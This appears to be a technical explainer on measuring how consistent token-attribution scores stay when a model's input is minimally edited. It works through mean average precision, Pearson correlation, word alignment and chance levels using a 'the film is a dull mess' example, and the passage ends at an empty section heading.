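# Comparing token attributions before and after an input is perturbed: mean average precision, Pearson correlation and related measures

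## What is compared, and why agreement is taken as evidence

A token attribution is a list of scores, one for each token in an input text, representing how important that token was to a model's prediction. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. For instance, when a classifier labels a film review as negative, the attribution might give "dull" a score of 0.50 and "a" a score of 0.01. Many procedures, called saliency methods, can produce such scores.

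Token attribution scores can't be checked against known correct values. A developer can check whether a review was negative, but has no record of how much the word "dull" contributed inside the network. Researchers therefore use indirect checks. In a common one, they edit the input in a way that should not change the model's reasoning, compute the attribution again, and measure how well the old and new scores agree. This agreement, usually called consistency, may be reported as a mean average precision (MAP), a Pearson correlation, or a related measure.

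Saliency methods need to be checked because they disagree with one another. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, applied three saliency methods to a language model's prediction of "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and got three different patterns of importance. The model, input and output were the same each time, so the differences came only from the saliency methods.

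### How saliency methods arrive at a score

Several methods start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score for its prediction changes when a number in the input changes by a tiny amount. A model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient has one entry for every dimension of that vector, when what people want is one number per token. Gradient times input gets there by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the embedding and adding up the products:

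score of a token = Σ x_d · ∂p/∂x_d, with the sum running over the dimensions d

Here x_d is the d-th number in the token's embedding and p is the model's score for its prediction. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as an approximation to the token's marginal influence under an infinitesimal change. The result is therefore a slope at one point, and in a deep network the slope a short distance away can be quite different.

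SmoothGrad deals with that by averaging the gradients from a number of copies of the embeddings (30 in Ding and Koehn's experiments), each with random noise added. Integrated gradients instead accumulates the gradient along a path from a baseline with no information, such as a sequence of all-zero embeddings, to the real input.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes attention weights at each layer, which set how heavily each position draws on every other position. The evaluator can take these weights as importance scores without computing a gradient. This takes little compute, but the scores are somewhat suspect. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) warn in *ERASER* that attention weights do not in general give faithful explanations. Their reason is probably that each position already contains information from other tokens by the time the weights apply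 to it, so a high weight on the position of "dull" partly reflects other words.

LIME treats the model as a black box. It runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as token scores.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be good in two senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) still defines both terms in nearly the same way. Plausibility is easier to measure. Annotators mark the tokens they consider decisive, and the evaluator checks how far these overlap with the model's top-scored tokens, together called a rationale.

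In the sentence "the film is a dull mess", almost anyone would mark "dull" and "mess" as important, so an attribution that ranks those two words highest is plausible. But a classifier might rely mostly on "film" if, in its training data, reviewers who wrote "film" happened to be harsher than reviewers who wrote "movie". A faithful attribution would then rank "film" highest, even though readers would find that implausible.

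Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also show why measuring whether explanations help people does not test faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system than without it, since sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. They conclude that neither human judgement of an explanation's quality nor human-provided labels should enter an evaluation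 of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

In practice, an attribution can also be plausible without being stable, or the reverse. Ding and Koehn examined sentences such as "The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because", where a model's expectation of a feminine pronoun should depend on "grandmother". They then replaced the nouns with others of the same gender. In one case, with an older recurrent network and SmoothGrad, the right noun scored above the wrong one, but the scores on the surrounding words shifted once the nouns changed. In another, with the same type of network and the plain gradient, the ranking stayed roughly the same after the swap, but the scores did not fit the prediction in either sentence. Testing for only one of the two properties would have missed one of these defects.

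### From an assumption to a test

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing attempts to test faithfulness without access to the model's true reasoning rest on three assumptions. The relevant one here is the Prediction Assumption, which is that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. From this they conclude that an interpretation method is unfaithful if it provides different interpretations for similar inputs and outputs.

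When a model makes the same prediction on two similar inputs, the assumption is that it reasoned in a similar way on both. A faithful attribution reflects that reasoning, so the two attributions should be similar. If they are very different, at least one of them fails to reflect how the model reasoned.

Agreement between attributions does not prove that they are faithful to the model. A saliency method that always gave the highest score to the last word, and lower scores to each word before it, would agree with itself perfectly on every pair of equally long sentences but carry no information about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one suitable counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would have to cover a very large number of examples or even the whole input space. The assumption itself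 is also open to dispute. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a large language model's output.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude, roughly, that every saliency method will eventually fail, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model, task and kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful. A graded measure of agreement, averaged over many pairs, suits that question much better than searching for counterexamples. The field has not settled on anything firmer since, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds that most treatments still define faithfulness informally or through specific tests.

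With continuous inputs, a tester can shift every number by a small amount and see whether the explanation changes. Words can't be shifted this way, and Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that this made such measures hard to apply to language. Researchers instead wrote the similar input by hand or from a template, and relied on knowledge of the language to judge that the edit should make no difference. For example, Ding and Koehn pair "The nun bought the son a gift because" with "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The basis for a model's choice between "she" and "he" should be the same in both.

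The comparison still depends on human judgement to decide which edits are harmless, though no longer to decide which tokens should score highly. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this rests on people's basic intuition about how a model decides. For the lopsided classifier that leaned on "film", a change from "film" to "movie" is not harmless, and a faithful attribution would have to change too.

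Consistency tests are easy to confuse with the better-known erasure tests because both alter the input. In an erasure test, such as those that DeYoung and colleagues built into ERASER, the evaluator deletes the top-scored tokens, an edit that should matter, and checks whether the model's prediction weakens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes tests of this family as the common way to assess faithfulness. In a consistency test, the evaluator instead makes an edit that should not matter and checks how much the attribution changes.

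Wang and colleagues argued that erasure is hard to apply outside classification, for example when a model has to extract an answer from a passage. They also objected that the text left after deletion may have no right answer. A review without its opinion words is neither positive nor negative, but a sentiment classifier must still choose one. A consistency test avoids both problems because the edited input is still a complete sentence with its own answer.

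### Who introduced which measure

Ding and Koehn introduced the Pearson correlation to this comparison. They tested language models on two kinds of grammatical agreement, a verb with its subject (24 sentence templates) and a pronoun with its antecedent (254 templates). For each pair, they correlated the saliency scores before and after the substitution, then averaged the correlations. The averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.80 depending on the network, saliency method and dataset. Because the spread was so wide, they advised against trusting any saliency method on a model without first checking it on that model.

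A group at Baidu introduced MAP. The usual reference is the 2022 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which presents it as a new metric, but the group had published the same formula a year earlier in *DuTrust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). *DuTrust* used it for sentiment analysis on 1,502 pairs of Chinese texts, each made up of a real user's text and a version that annotators had altered. The 2022 benchmark extended it to English and to two more tasks, textual similarity and reading comprehension.

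Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe both measures in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*. They credit MAP to the 2021 paper and Pearson to Ding and Koehn, and explain that MAP compares the order of the tokens by importance, whereas Pearson compares the importance values.

Pearson correlation depends on the scores as well as their order, so it is not strictly a way to compare rankings, although people sometimes describe both it and mean average precision that way. Suppose three tokens score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 before an edit and 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 after it. The ranking is identical, but the Pearson correlation is about 0.95 because the relative gaps between the scores have changed. Spearman correlation uses only the rank positions, so it would be exactly 1. Newer work also uses Spearman correlation, including *Context Dependence and Reliability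 in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which uses it to report how stable attribution rankings are under paraphrase.

### A six-token example

Suppose the original input is "the film is a dull mess" and the perturbed input is "the movie is a dull mess". A sentiment classifier labels both as negative, and the same saliency method produces a set of token scores for each. The scores here are invented, and each set adds up to 1.

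| Token (original / perturbed) | Original score | Original rank | Perturbed score | Perturbed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.02 | 5 | 0.04 | 4 |
| film / movie | 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| is | 0.05 | 4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| a | 0.01 | 6 | 0.02 | 6 |
| dull | 0.50 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 |
| mess | 0.32 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |

From most to least important, the original ranking is dull, mess, film, is, the, a. The perturbed ranking is mess, dull, movie, the, is, a. (This treats "movie" as the counterpart of "film", which seems obvious but is a decision that somebody has to make.)

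In the ranking, "dull" and "mess" have swapped places at the top, and "is" and "the" have swapped further down. Each of these words moved by one place, but most people would care more about the first swap because it changes which word counts as the main reason for the verdict. The second swap involves two words with almost no weight, whose scores differed by 0.03 before the edit and by 0.01 after it.

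The attribution of "dull" fell by 0.21, by far the largest change in the table, while "mess" and the replaced word gained 0.10 each. The replaced word's attribution doubled when "film" became "movie", but the ranking doesn't show this because the word stayed in third place.

How serious the change looks also depends on how many of the top-ranked tokens a person sees. Wang and colleagues set the length of a rationale to the average length of the human-marked ones, which was 20.1% of the input for English sentiment analysis. For a six-token input, that is one word, so the rationale changes completely, from "dull" to "mess". A two-word rationale would contain "dull" and "mess" both times and show no change.

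## Choosing perturbations and preparing the scores

The film and movie sentences are one pair, but a real test uses hundreds or thousands. For each pair, the evaluator chooses an edit, reduces the saliency method's raw output to one score per word, and matches the words of the two inputs. These choices affect the final number, but papers often describe them only in an appendix.

### Substitutions from templates

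Ding and Koehn used two existing datasets instead of editing sentences one at a time. They took 24 templates for verbs from Syneval and 254 for pronouns from Winobias. Each template fixes the frame of a sentence and varies the nouns. They paired the first sentence of each template with others from the same template.

The pronoun pairs keep the gender of each noun, and the verb pairs keep its number. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb must be singular because "consultant" is singular. Replacing "consultant" with another singular noun and "parents" with another plural noun doesn't change that reason.

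Ding and Koehn also narrowed what the model had to predict, because an ordinary next-word prediction depends on several things at once. When a model continues "At the polling station people" with "vote", the plural form depends on "people" and the choice of verb depends on "polling station". They therefore replaced the model's final layer with one trained to output only a grammatical tag, such as "plural" or "feminine", so that swapping one feminine noun for another would change much less of what the prediction depends on.

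They built two more datasets from natural text but left them out of this test because they found it hard to edit such text without changing how the prediction should be interpreted. The remaining pairs are clean but cover a narrow range of text, so a good score on pronoun gender is weak evidence of how well a method would do on film reviews.

### Edits made by hand

The two Baidu benchmarks cover more ground because annotators edited the texts themselves. Both use the same three kinds of edit.

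| Edit | Example from Wang and colleagues | Example from Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dispensable words | "what are some reasons to travel alone" → "list some reasons to travel alone" | "unfortunately" added before "the man's eyes were stabbed by broken glass" |
| Important words | "i hate you" → "i dislike you" | "stabbed" → "pierced" |
| Syntax | "the customer commented the hotel" → "the hotel is commented by the customer" | "the man's eyes were stabbed by broken glass" → "the broken glass stabbed the man's eyes" |

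(Neither version of the hotel sentence is good English, and an edit to an odd sentence may change more than its syntax.)

In both projects, two annotators wrote the edited examples and two others reviewed and corrected them. Every original has at least one edited version, and every type of edit has at least 100 examples. Wang and colleagues report that the examples were more than 95% accurate after review. But reviewers can check only the text and its correct answer, not the model's reasoning.

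Models don't always respond to perturbations as annotators expect. Shen and colleagues expected changes in syntax not to affect predictions, but on their Chinese data these changes reduced one model's accuracy from 47.0% to 31.7% in the set that tests word meaning and from 26.1% to 15.9% in the set that tests reasoning. To compare attributions for the same prediction, an evaluator has to check that the prediction is unchanged and exclude the pairs where it differs.

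### The trouble with important words

Both Baidu papers, written in the same year, expect the prediction and the rationale to stay the same when a perturbation changes dispensable words or syntax. They contradict each other on important words. Wang and colleagues state that the model's prediction and its rationale should both change, although elsewhere they write only that the prediction may change. Shen and colleagues state that the rationale changes and the prediction does not.

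Yet both compute MAP over all the pairs, important words included, and treat a higher value as better. Taken literally, this penalises a saliency method for doing what the annotators expected. Wang and colleagues also state a more careful standard, that the change in the rationales should be consistent with the change in the prediction. MAP can't measure this because its formula doesn't include the prediction.

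More charitably, "the rationale changes" could mean only that it now contains a different word. If "dislike" takes the top place from "hate", the list of important words changes but the pattern of importance stays the same. High agreement would then be the right target, provided the evaluator treats "dislike" as the counterpart of "hate". But this reading doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues expect a new prediction, or account for differences in strength. "Dislike" is milder than "hate", so a sentiment model could reasonably rely on it a little less and on the other words a little more.

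Shen and colleagues report MAP separately for each kind of edit, which shows how much this matters in practice. For RoBERTa-base, a mid-sized language model from 2019, with attention weights as the scores, the Chinese results included these:

| Test set | Dispensable words | Important words | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.906 | 0.834 | 0.810 |
| Word meaning | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.700 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.648 |

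The drop from 0.906 to 0.834 on grammar could mean either that the attributions were less stable when an important word changed or that they correctly followed the change, and the scores alone can't show which.

It is sensible to report each kind of edit separately and to base claims about stability on edits where everyone expects no change. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* breaks its results down by type of prompt change because different edits test different aspects of a saliency method, and an average over all of them can hide these differences.

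### Generating pairs automatically

Handmade pairs are slow to produce, so researchers have tried to automate the edits. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, replaced single words in film reviews. Their program hides one noun, verb or adjective and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate 30 replacements. It keeps only those that WordNet, a lexical database, lists as synonyms of the hidden word, then picks the remaining word that BERT ranks highest. For example, it replaces "piece" with "slice" and "story" with "narrative".

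People who checked 100 of these edits found that 91 kept the same sentiment. For all 91, they also judged that the same rationale would still support the prediction. The second judgement matters more for a consistency test, because two sentences can have the same meaning but need different words as the rationale. The procedure still has flaws. One published example changes "Errol Morris has often dealt with" to "Errol Morris have often dealt with", presumably because WordNet lists both forms under one verb.

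Large language models can now write the edited version directly. Most recent work on this tests whether rewording changes a model's answers, but the original and reworded pairs would also work for comparing attributions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a single prompt that requests five paraphrases of each benchmark question, with instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions as questions. The model refused to paraphrase only 31 of the 53,966 questions. Checking the quality of the paraphrases is harder than generating them.

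*Hallucination-R1* (2026) had at least three graduate students judge each of 500 pairs of original and paraphrased questions, made from 100 original questions. The students saw only the two questions, and accepted a pair only if the paraphrase preserved the key entities, relations and conditions, and whatever else the answer depended on. The majority verdicts broadly matched those of the language models that had judged the same kind of pairs, which is encouraging for researchers who can't afford human annotators.

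Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) got less reassuring results in *Say It Another Way*. They asked two language models for specific kinds of paraphrase, such as a new preposition, a synonym or a switch between active and passive voice. When asking for a new preposition, for example, they told the models not to use synonyms. People then judged whether 4,452 of the paraphrases followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural, and the researchers built an automatic filter to imitate these judgements.

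| Kind of paraphrase | Precision of the filter (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.56 | 89.96 | 91.24 |
| Prepositions | 88.74 | 90.68 | 89.70 |
| African American English | 82.73 | 76.47 | 79.48 |
| Synonyms | 66.57 | 90.64 | 76.76 |
| Voice change | 42.60 | 72.39 | 53.64 |

Precision is the share of paraphrases passing the filter that people had also accepted, recall is the share of acceptable paraphrases that passed, and F1 combines the two. People had rejected more than half of the voice changes that passed. The generating models often rearranged a sentence without changing its voice, or added synonyms without being asked to. Even for synonyms, the most natural edit for a consistency test, people had rejected about one in three that passed. An evaluator who uses such a filter should therefore have people judge a sample, using the question about the rationale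 that Zheng and colleagues asked.

When no paraphrase passes the filter in this pipeline, Chataigner and colleagues keep the original sentence. This is harmless in an audit of answers, but in a consistency test it creates a pair of identical inputs. Most saliency methods will give both inputs the same scores, so each such pair adds a perfect result to the average. The evaluator should drop these pairs.

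The purpose of the paraphrases also matters. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) asked ChatGPT for loose paraphrases with a different syntactic structure, then kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65. Such pairs are suitable for separating meaning from wording, which was the paper's aim, but they are a very poor choice for comparing token attributions because many of their words have no obvious counterpart.

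### From raw output to one score per word

The evaluator then runs the saliency method on both inputs in each pair. The method rarely outputs exactly one score per word.

With gradient methods, the evaluator first has to combine the scores for a token's embedding dimensions, and gradient times input is only one way to do it. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two others, for a token with per-dimension scores u_1, ..., u_d:

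mean = (u_1 + ... + u_d) / d

L2 norm = √(u_1² + ... + u_d²)

Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the mean, which can also be negative, while the norm is never negative. If a token has two dimensions that score 0.3 and −0.3, the mean is 0 and the norm is about 0.42, so the token looks irrelevant by the mean and fairly important by the norm.

Ding and Koehn rejected the norm because it discards the sign, which they needed. In their sentence about U.S. companies, the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" push towards "is", so a good attribution for "are" should give them negative scores. The choice greatly affected their plausibility results. For a transformer with SmoothGrad on the Winobias sentences, 99.4% of cases passed with gradient times input and 43.7% passed with the norm.

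**Signed or absolute scores.** If a method gives signed scores, the evaluator can still discard the signs. *TopEx* (2023) takes absolute values when it combines word scores across many texts, so that only the size of a word's influence counts. This suits a list of influential words, but it can hide a reversal in a consistency test. If a word scores 0.30 before the edit and −0.30 after it, the word has gone from supporting the prediction to opposing it, but its absolute score is unchanged. Discarding the signs can also change the ranking, because a word with the lowest signed score, such as −0.40, may have the highest absolute score.

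*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both signed and absolute SHAP scores. SHAP scores a token by how much the model's output changes, on average, when the token is added to various subsets of the others. The paper compares the signed scores of two inputs to measure consistency, but ranks tokens by absolute score to choose which five to mask in an erasure test. This is fine as long as nobody assumes that both tests concern the same ranking. Signed scores are the safer default for measuring consistency because they keep more of the information, and both inputs must get the same treatment.

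**Word pieces.** Language models split less common words into pieces. In an example from *DePass* (2025), "Catalonia" becomes "Catal" and "onia", and each piece gets its own score. An edit can change the number of pieces, so two inputs with the same number of words may have score lists of different lengths.

Wang and colleagues add up the attention weights of a word's pieces. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does the same with SHAP scores, because the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and summing the pieces keeps that total the same. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the score of the highest-scoring piece instead.

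Suppose the model in the running example splits "movie" into two pieces with scores of 0.12 and 0.08, though it probably wouldn't split such a common word. The sum is 0.20, the figure in the table, which is double the 0.10 of "film". The maximum is 0.12. The mean is 0.10, which would make the word's attribution appear unchanged.

The choice doesn't always matter this much. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports the same overall trend with sums and with maxima, but its units were whole worked examples in a prompt, each many tokens long. For single words, summing is better whenever the scores are meant to add up to a particular total, though a word can then gain importance just by having more pieces. If the evaluator also wants absolute values, the order of the two steps matters. Pieces that score 0.2 and −0.2 give 0 if the evaluator sums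 first and 0.4 if they take absolute values first.

Tokenizers usually mark where a new word starts, but the procedure in *Explaining News Bias Detection* still needed extra rules to find word boundaries in merged strings such as "tuesdayquoting". Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that scoring a long text word by word takes a lot of computation and misses meaning that spans several words, so *CafGa* lets users define longer segments. A consistency test can also use segments, provided that their boundaries fall in the same places in both inputs.

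Many models add special tokens to the start and end of an input, and most saliency methods score these along with the words. The same special tokens appear in both inputs of a pair, so if they score highly in both, they raise the measured agreement regardless of how well the scores for the words match. It is best to remove them from both lists before comparing.

Whether the start and end markers receive a nonzero score can depend on the choice of baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. Shen and colleagues use a baseline that keeps the markers and replaces only the text between them, so the difference at the markers is zero and so is their score. Wang and colleagues use a baseline of all-zero embeddings, with which the markers can receive nonzero scores.

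**Repeated words.** LIME assigns one score to each distinct word in the input. In "a dull plot and a dull ending", both occurrences of "dull" would get the same score, even if the model relied on only one of them. Wang and colleagues consider this a serious limitation when the input consists of two sentences or a passage and a question, where position matters a great deal. The other methods described so far score each occurrence separately, but code that looks words up by spelling can still mix up the scores. Numbering the occurrences, as "dull-1" and "dull-2", prevents this.

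### Matching the words

The evaluator still has to decide which scores in the two lists correspond. Sakib and colleagues define consistency as the cosine similarity between two lists of SHAP scores, but their definition includes no rule for matching the scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and it is 1 for identical lists.

Comparing the lists by position works for a one-word swap but fails when an edit adds a word. Suppose someone puts "honestly" in front of "the film is a dull mess", the new word scores 0, and the other six words keep their scores. The attribution has not meaningfully changed, but a comparison by position now pairs "the" with "honestly", "film" with "the" and so on. The cosine similarity is then 0.47, whereas it would be 1 if each word were matched with itself.

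Shen and colleagues align the lists before they compute Pearson correlations. They pair each word that appears in only one of the inputs with a virtual token that has a score of 0. When "what are some reasons to travel alone" becomes "list some reasons to travel alone", five words match. "What", "are" and "list" each appear in only one version, so the comparison covers eight pairs, three of which include a virtual token.

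Scoring an absent word as zero is reasonable, since it can't contribute to a prediction. But zero is the lowest possible attention weight, because those weights are never negative, while it falls somewhere in the middle of signed scores. The same inserted word can therefore look like a bigger or smaller disturbance depending on whether scores can be negative.

Shen and colleagues leave syntax changes out of the Pearson calculation because they find such pairs difficult to align. In the broken glass sentence, for example, "man's", "eyes", "stabbed", "broken" and "glass" all have clear counterparts, but "were" and "by" disappear, and a second "the" appears before "broken". Someone could match the clear cases and give the rest virtual tokens, but this would add several zeros that reflect English grammar rather than the model. They include syntax changes in MAP, which doesn't need paired scores,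 and also report a second MAP value without those pairs to keep the two measures comparable.

In the running example, only one decision is open:

- **Alignment (a)** matches "film" with "movie". There are six pairs.
- **Alignment (b)** leaves "film" and "movie" unmatched, so each gets a virtual token. There are seven pairs.

| Pair (original – perturbed) | Original score | Perturbed score | In (a) | In (b) |
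|---|---|---|---|---|
| the – the | 0.02 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| film – movie | 0.10 | 0.20 | yes | no |
| film – virtual token | 0.10 | 0.00 | no | yes |
| virtual token – movie | 0.00 | 0.20 | no | yes |
| is – is | 0.05 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| a – a | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| dull – dull | 0.50 | 0.29 | yes | yes |
| mess – mess | 0.32 | 0.42 | yes | yes |

A measure that only compares ranked lists does not need the virtual tokens. Under (b), "film" appears in one list and "movie" in the other, and the measure treats them as unrelated.

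For a one-word swap, (a) is the better choice. It still shows that the word's score doubled, whereas (b) penalizes every saliency method, however stable, just because the spelling changed. Ding and Koehn's templates lead naturally to (a), since the new noun takes the old one's position. Shen and colleagues give deleted and inserted words as their examples of unaligned tokens, which suggests that they too align a replaced word with its replacement. But a program that matches words by exact spelling will produce (b) by default.

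## Computing mean average precision

After matching the words, the evaluator sorts each list from the most important word to the least, and MAP compares the two orders.

Wang and colleagues define it for one pair of inputs:

MAP = (1/|Xᵖ|) · Σ_i (1/i) · Σ_j G(xᵖ_j, Xᵒ_1:i), with i running from 1 to |Xᵖ| and j from 1 to i

- Xᵒ and Xᵖ are the sorted token lists of the original and the perturbed input.
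- |Xᵖ| is the number of tokens in Xᵖ.
- xᵖ_j is the token at rank j in Xᵖ.
- Xᵒ_1:i is the list of the top i tokens in Xᵒ.
- G(x, Y) is 1 if the token x is in the list Y, and 0 if it isn't.

The inner sum counts how many of the perturbed input's top i tokens are also in the original's top i. Dividing by i turns the count into a share, and the outer sum averages that share over every depth i. For lists of equal length, a MAP of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

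The formula gives the score for a single pair, so the score for a test set is the average over its pairs. Shen and colleagues use the same formula and report the result as a fraction, such as 0.85, while Wang and colleagues multiply it by 100.

### Working the example

The original order was "dull", "mess", "film", "is", "the", "a". The table goes down the perturbed order one word at a time. Alignment (a) matches "movie" with "film", and alignment (b) doesn't.

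| Depth | Word added | Shared words (a) | Share (a) | Shared words (b) | Share (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mess | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | dull | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | movie | 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | the | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | is | 5 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 6 | a | 6 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Average | | | **0.79** | | **0.63** |

At depth 1 the lists have nothing in common, because one has "dull" and the other has "mess". At depth 2 both lists contain both words, so the swap no longer matters. The same thing happens with "is" and "the" at depths 4 and 5.

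The formula shows how much (b) costs a perfectly stable saliency method. If the perturbed order had been dull, mess, movie, is, the, a, the MAP under (b) would be 0.84 instead of 1. In general, when a replaced word keeps its rank r in a list of n words and the evaluator leaves it unmatched, the cost is

(1/n) · (1/r + 1/(r+1) + ... + 1/n)

With six words, the penalty is 0.03 if the unmatched word is ranked last, 0.16 if it is third and 0.41 if it is first. If an annotator replaced the top-ranked word "dull" with "boring" and nothing else changed, a program that matches words by spelling would therefore report a MAP of 0.59. The penalty is largest for edits to important words, where it is already unclear how to interpret the score.

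### The name, and what the measure really is

"Mean average precision" is an established term in information retrieval, where it has a different meaning. A retrieval test has a fixed set of relevant documents, and precision at a given rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant. The *MeanAveragePrecision* metric in the Keras software library averages the precision values at the rank of each relevant item. The "mean" usually refers to a further average over many searches.

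Applying this to the example requires choosing which words count as relevant. If the original's top two words, "dull" and "mess", are relevant, they occupy ranks 1 and 2 in the perturbed ranking. The precision is 1 at both ranks, so the average precision is 1.0, compared with 0.79 from the formula of Wang and colleagues. If only "dull" is relevant, the average precision is 0.5. If the original's top four words are relevant, it is 0.95. If all six words are relevant, it is 1.0 for any order.

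The retrieval version of average precision changes only when a relevant item trades places with an irrelevant one, although TREC's *Average Precision*, a slide from the Text Retrieval Conference, lists as an advantage that changing a single rank will change the score. Swapping "dull" and "mess" leaves the retrieval measure at 1.0, so it is a poor choice for checking whether the main reason for a prediction has changed. An evaluator who uses a library's ready-made average precision function will therefore compute the wrong measure.

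In the formula of Wang and colleagues, the set of "relevant" tokens grows with the depth. At depth 1 it is the original's top token, at depth 2 its top two, and so on. People who compare rankings usually call this measure average overlap. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures* (2014) gives the parts their usual names: the overlap at depth k is the number of items that two top-k lists share, and the agreement is the overlap divided by k. Average overlap is the plain average of the agreement over all depths. (Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the same numbers.)

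This connection is useful because researchers had studied related measures long before anyone applied MAP to token attributions. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, wanted a measure that can handle items missing from one of the lists, gives more weight to high ranks, and is monotonic in depth, meaning roughly that looking further down the lists can't make them less similar. MAP has the first two properties but not the third. Under alignment (b), the MAP over the first three depths is 0.56, and including the fourth lowers it to 0.54.

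*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) introduced several distance measures for lists of top items and distinguished true metrics from those that only come close. A metric obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For lists of equal length, 1 − MAP is a metric. Its term at each depth i is the number of tokens found in only one of the two top-i lists, divided by 2i, and counts of this kind obey the inequality. This helps when annotators have made several edited versions of one original. If two versions each have a MAP of 0.9 with the original, the MAP between them is at least 0.8.

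### What a single change costs

Suppose two ranked lists of n tokens are identical, and then the tokens at ranks i and i+1 are swapped in one of them. Only the top-i lists now contain different tokens, and they differ by one token, so the share of tokens in common at that depth falls by 1/i and MAP falls by 1/(i·n).

In the example, swapping "dull" and "mess" lowers MAP by 1/(1·6), or 0.17, and swapping "is" and "the" lowers it by 1/(4·6), or 0.04. Subtracting both from 1 gives 0.79 again. The first swap therefore lowers MAP four times as much as the second. The first swap should count for more, although most people would probably want a bigger difference.

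Because MAP divides by n, changes at the top of the ranking have little effect on it when the input is long. In a passage of 150 words, swapping the top two lowers MAP by less than 0.01. Even if the most important word dropped to last place while the others kept their order, MAP would still be 0.96, which is very misleading for anyone who reads only the first few words of the ranking.

One remedy is to cut both lists after the top k tokens and average over depths 1 to k. With the top 15 of the 150 words, the same drop from first place to last gives a MAP of 0.78. But a given score then means something different from the same score on the full lists.

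### Chance level and lowest possible score

Suppose the two orders contain the same n tokens but have nothing to do with each other. A token in the perturbed top i then has a probability of i/n of also being in the original's top i, so the expected share at depth i is i/n. The average over all depths is

(1/n) · (1/n + 2/n + ... + n/n) = (n+1)/(2n)

Unrelated rankings score 0.58 on average for six tokens, 0.53 for 20, and close to 0.5 for long inputs. Readers used to correlations, where unrelated rankings score about 0, may mistake 0.5 for moderate agreement.

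The example's score of 0.79 is less impressive given that the chance level is 0.58. Of the 720 possible orders of six words, 48, or one in 15, would score at least 0.79 against the original order. For unrelated orders of n tokens, the standard deviation of MAP is √((n+1)/12)/n, which is about 0.13 for six tokens and 0.07 for 20. The score for a single short pair is therefore weak evidence. An average over several hundred pairs varies much less, so even a small difference from the chance level is meaningful.

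It helps to put the score on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement:

rescaled MAP = (MAP − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The example comes out at exactly 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical.

Complete lists can't score near 0. When i is more than half of n, two top-i lists drawn from the same n tokens must share at least 2i − n of them, because there aren't enough tokens to fill both lists without overlap. Completely reversing the order gives this minimum at every depth, and therefore the lowest possible MAP. For six tokens, the shared fractions at depths 1 to 6 are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.38. For 20 tokens, the minimum MAP is 0.33. As n grows, the minimum approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, from above.

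For lists cut after the top k of n tokens, the expected share at each depth i is still i/n, but the average covers only depths 1 to k, so the chance level becomes (k+1)/(2n). For the top 15 of 150 tokens, this is about 0.05. The lowest possible score is 0 when k is at most half of n, because the two lists can then have no tokens in common.

### A score of 18.0, and whether the lists were complete

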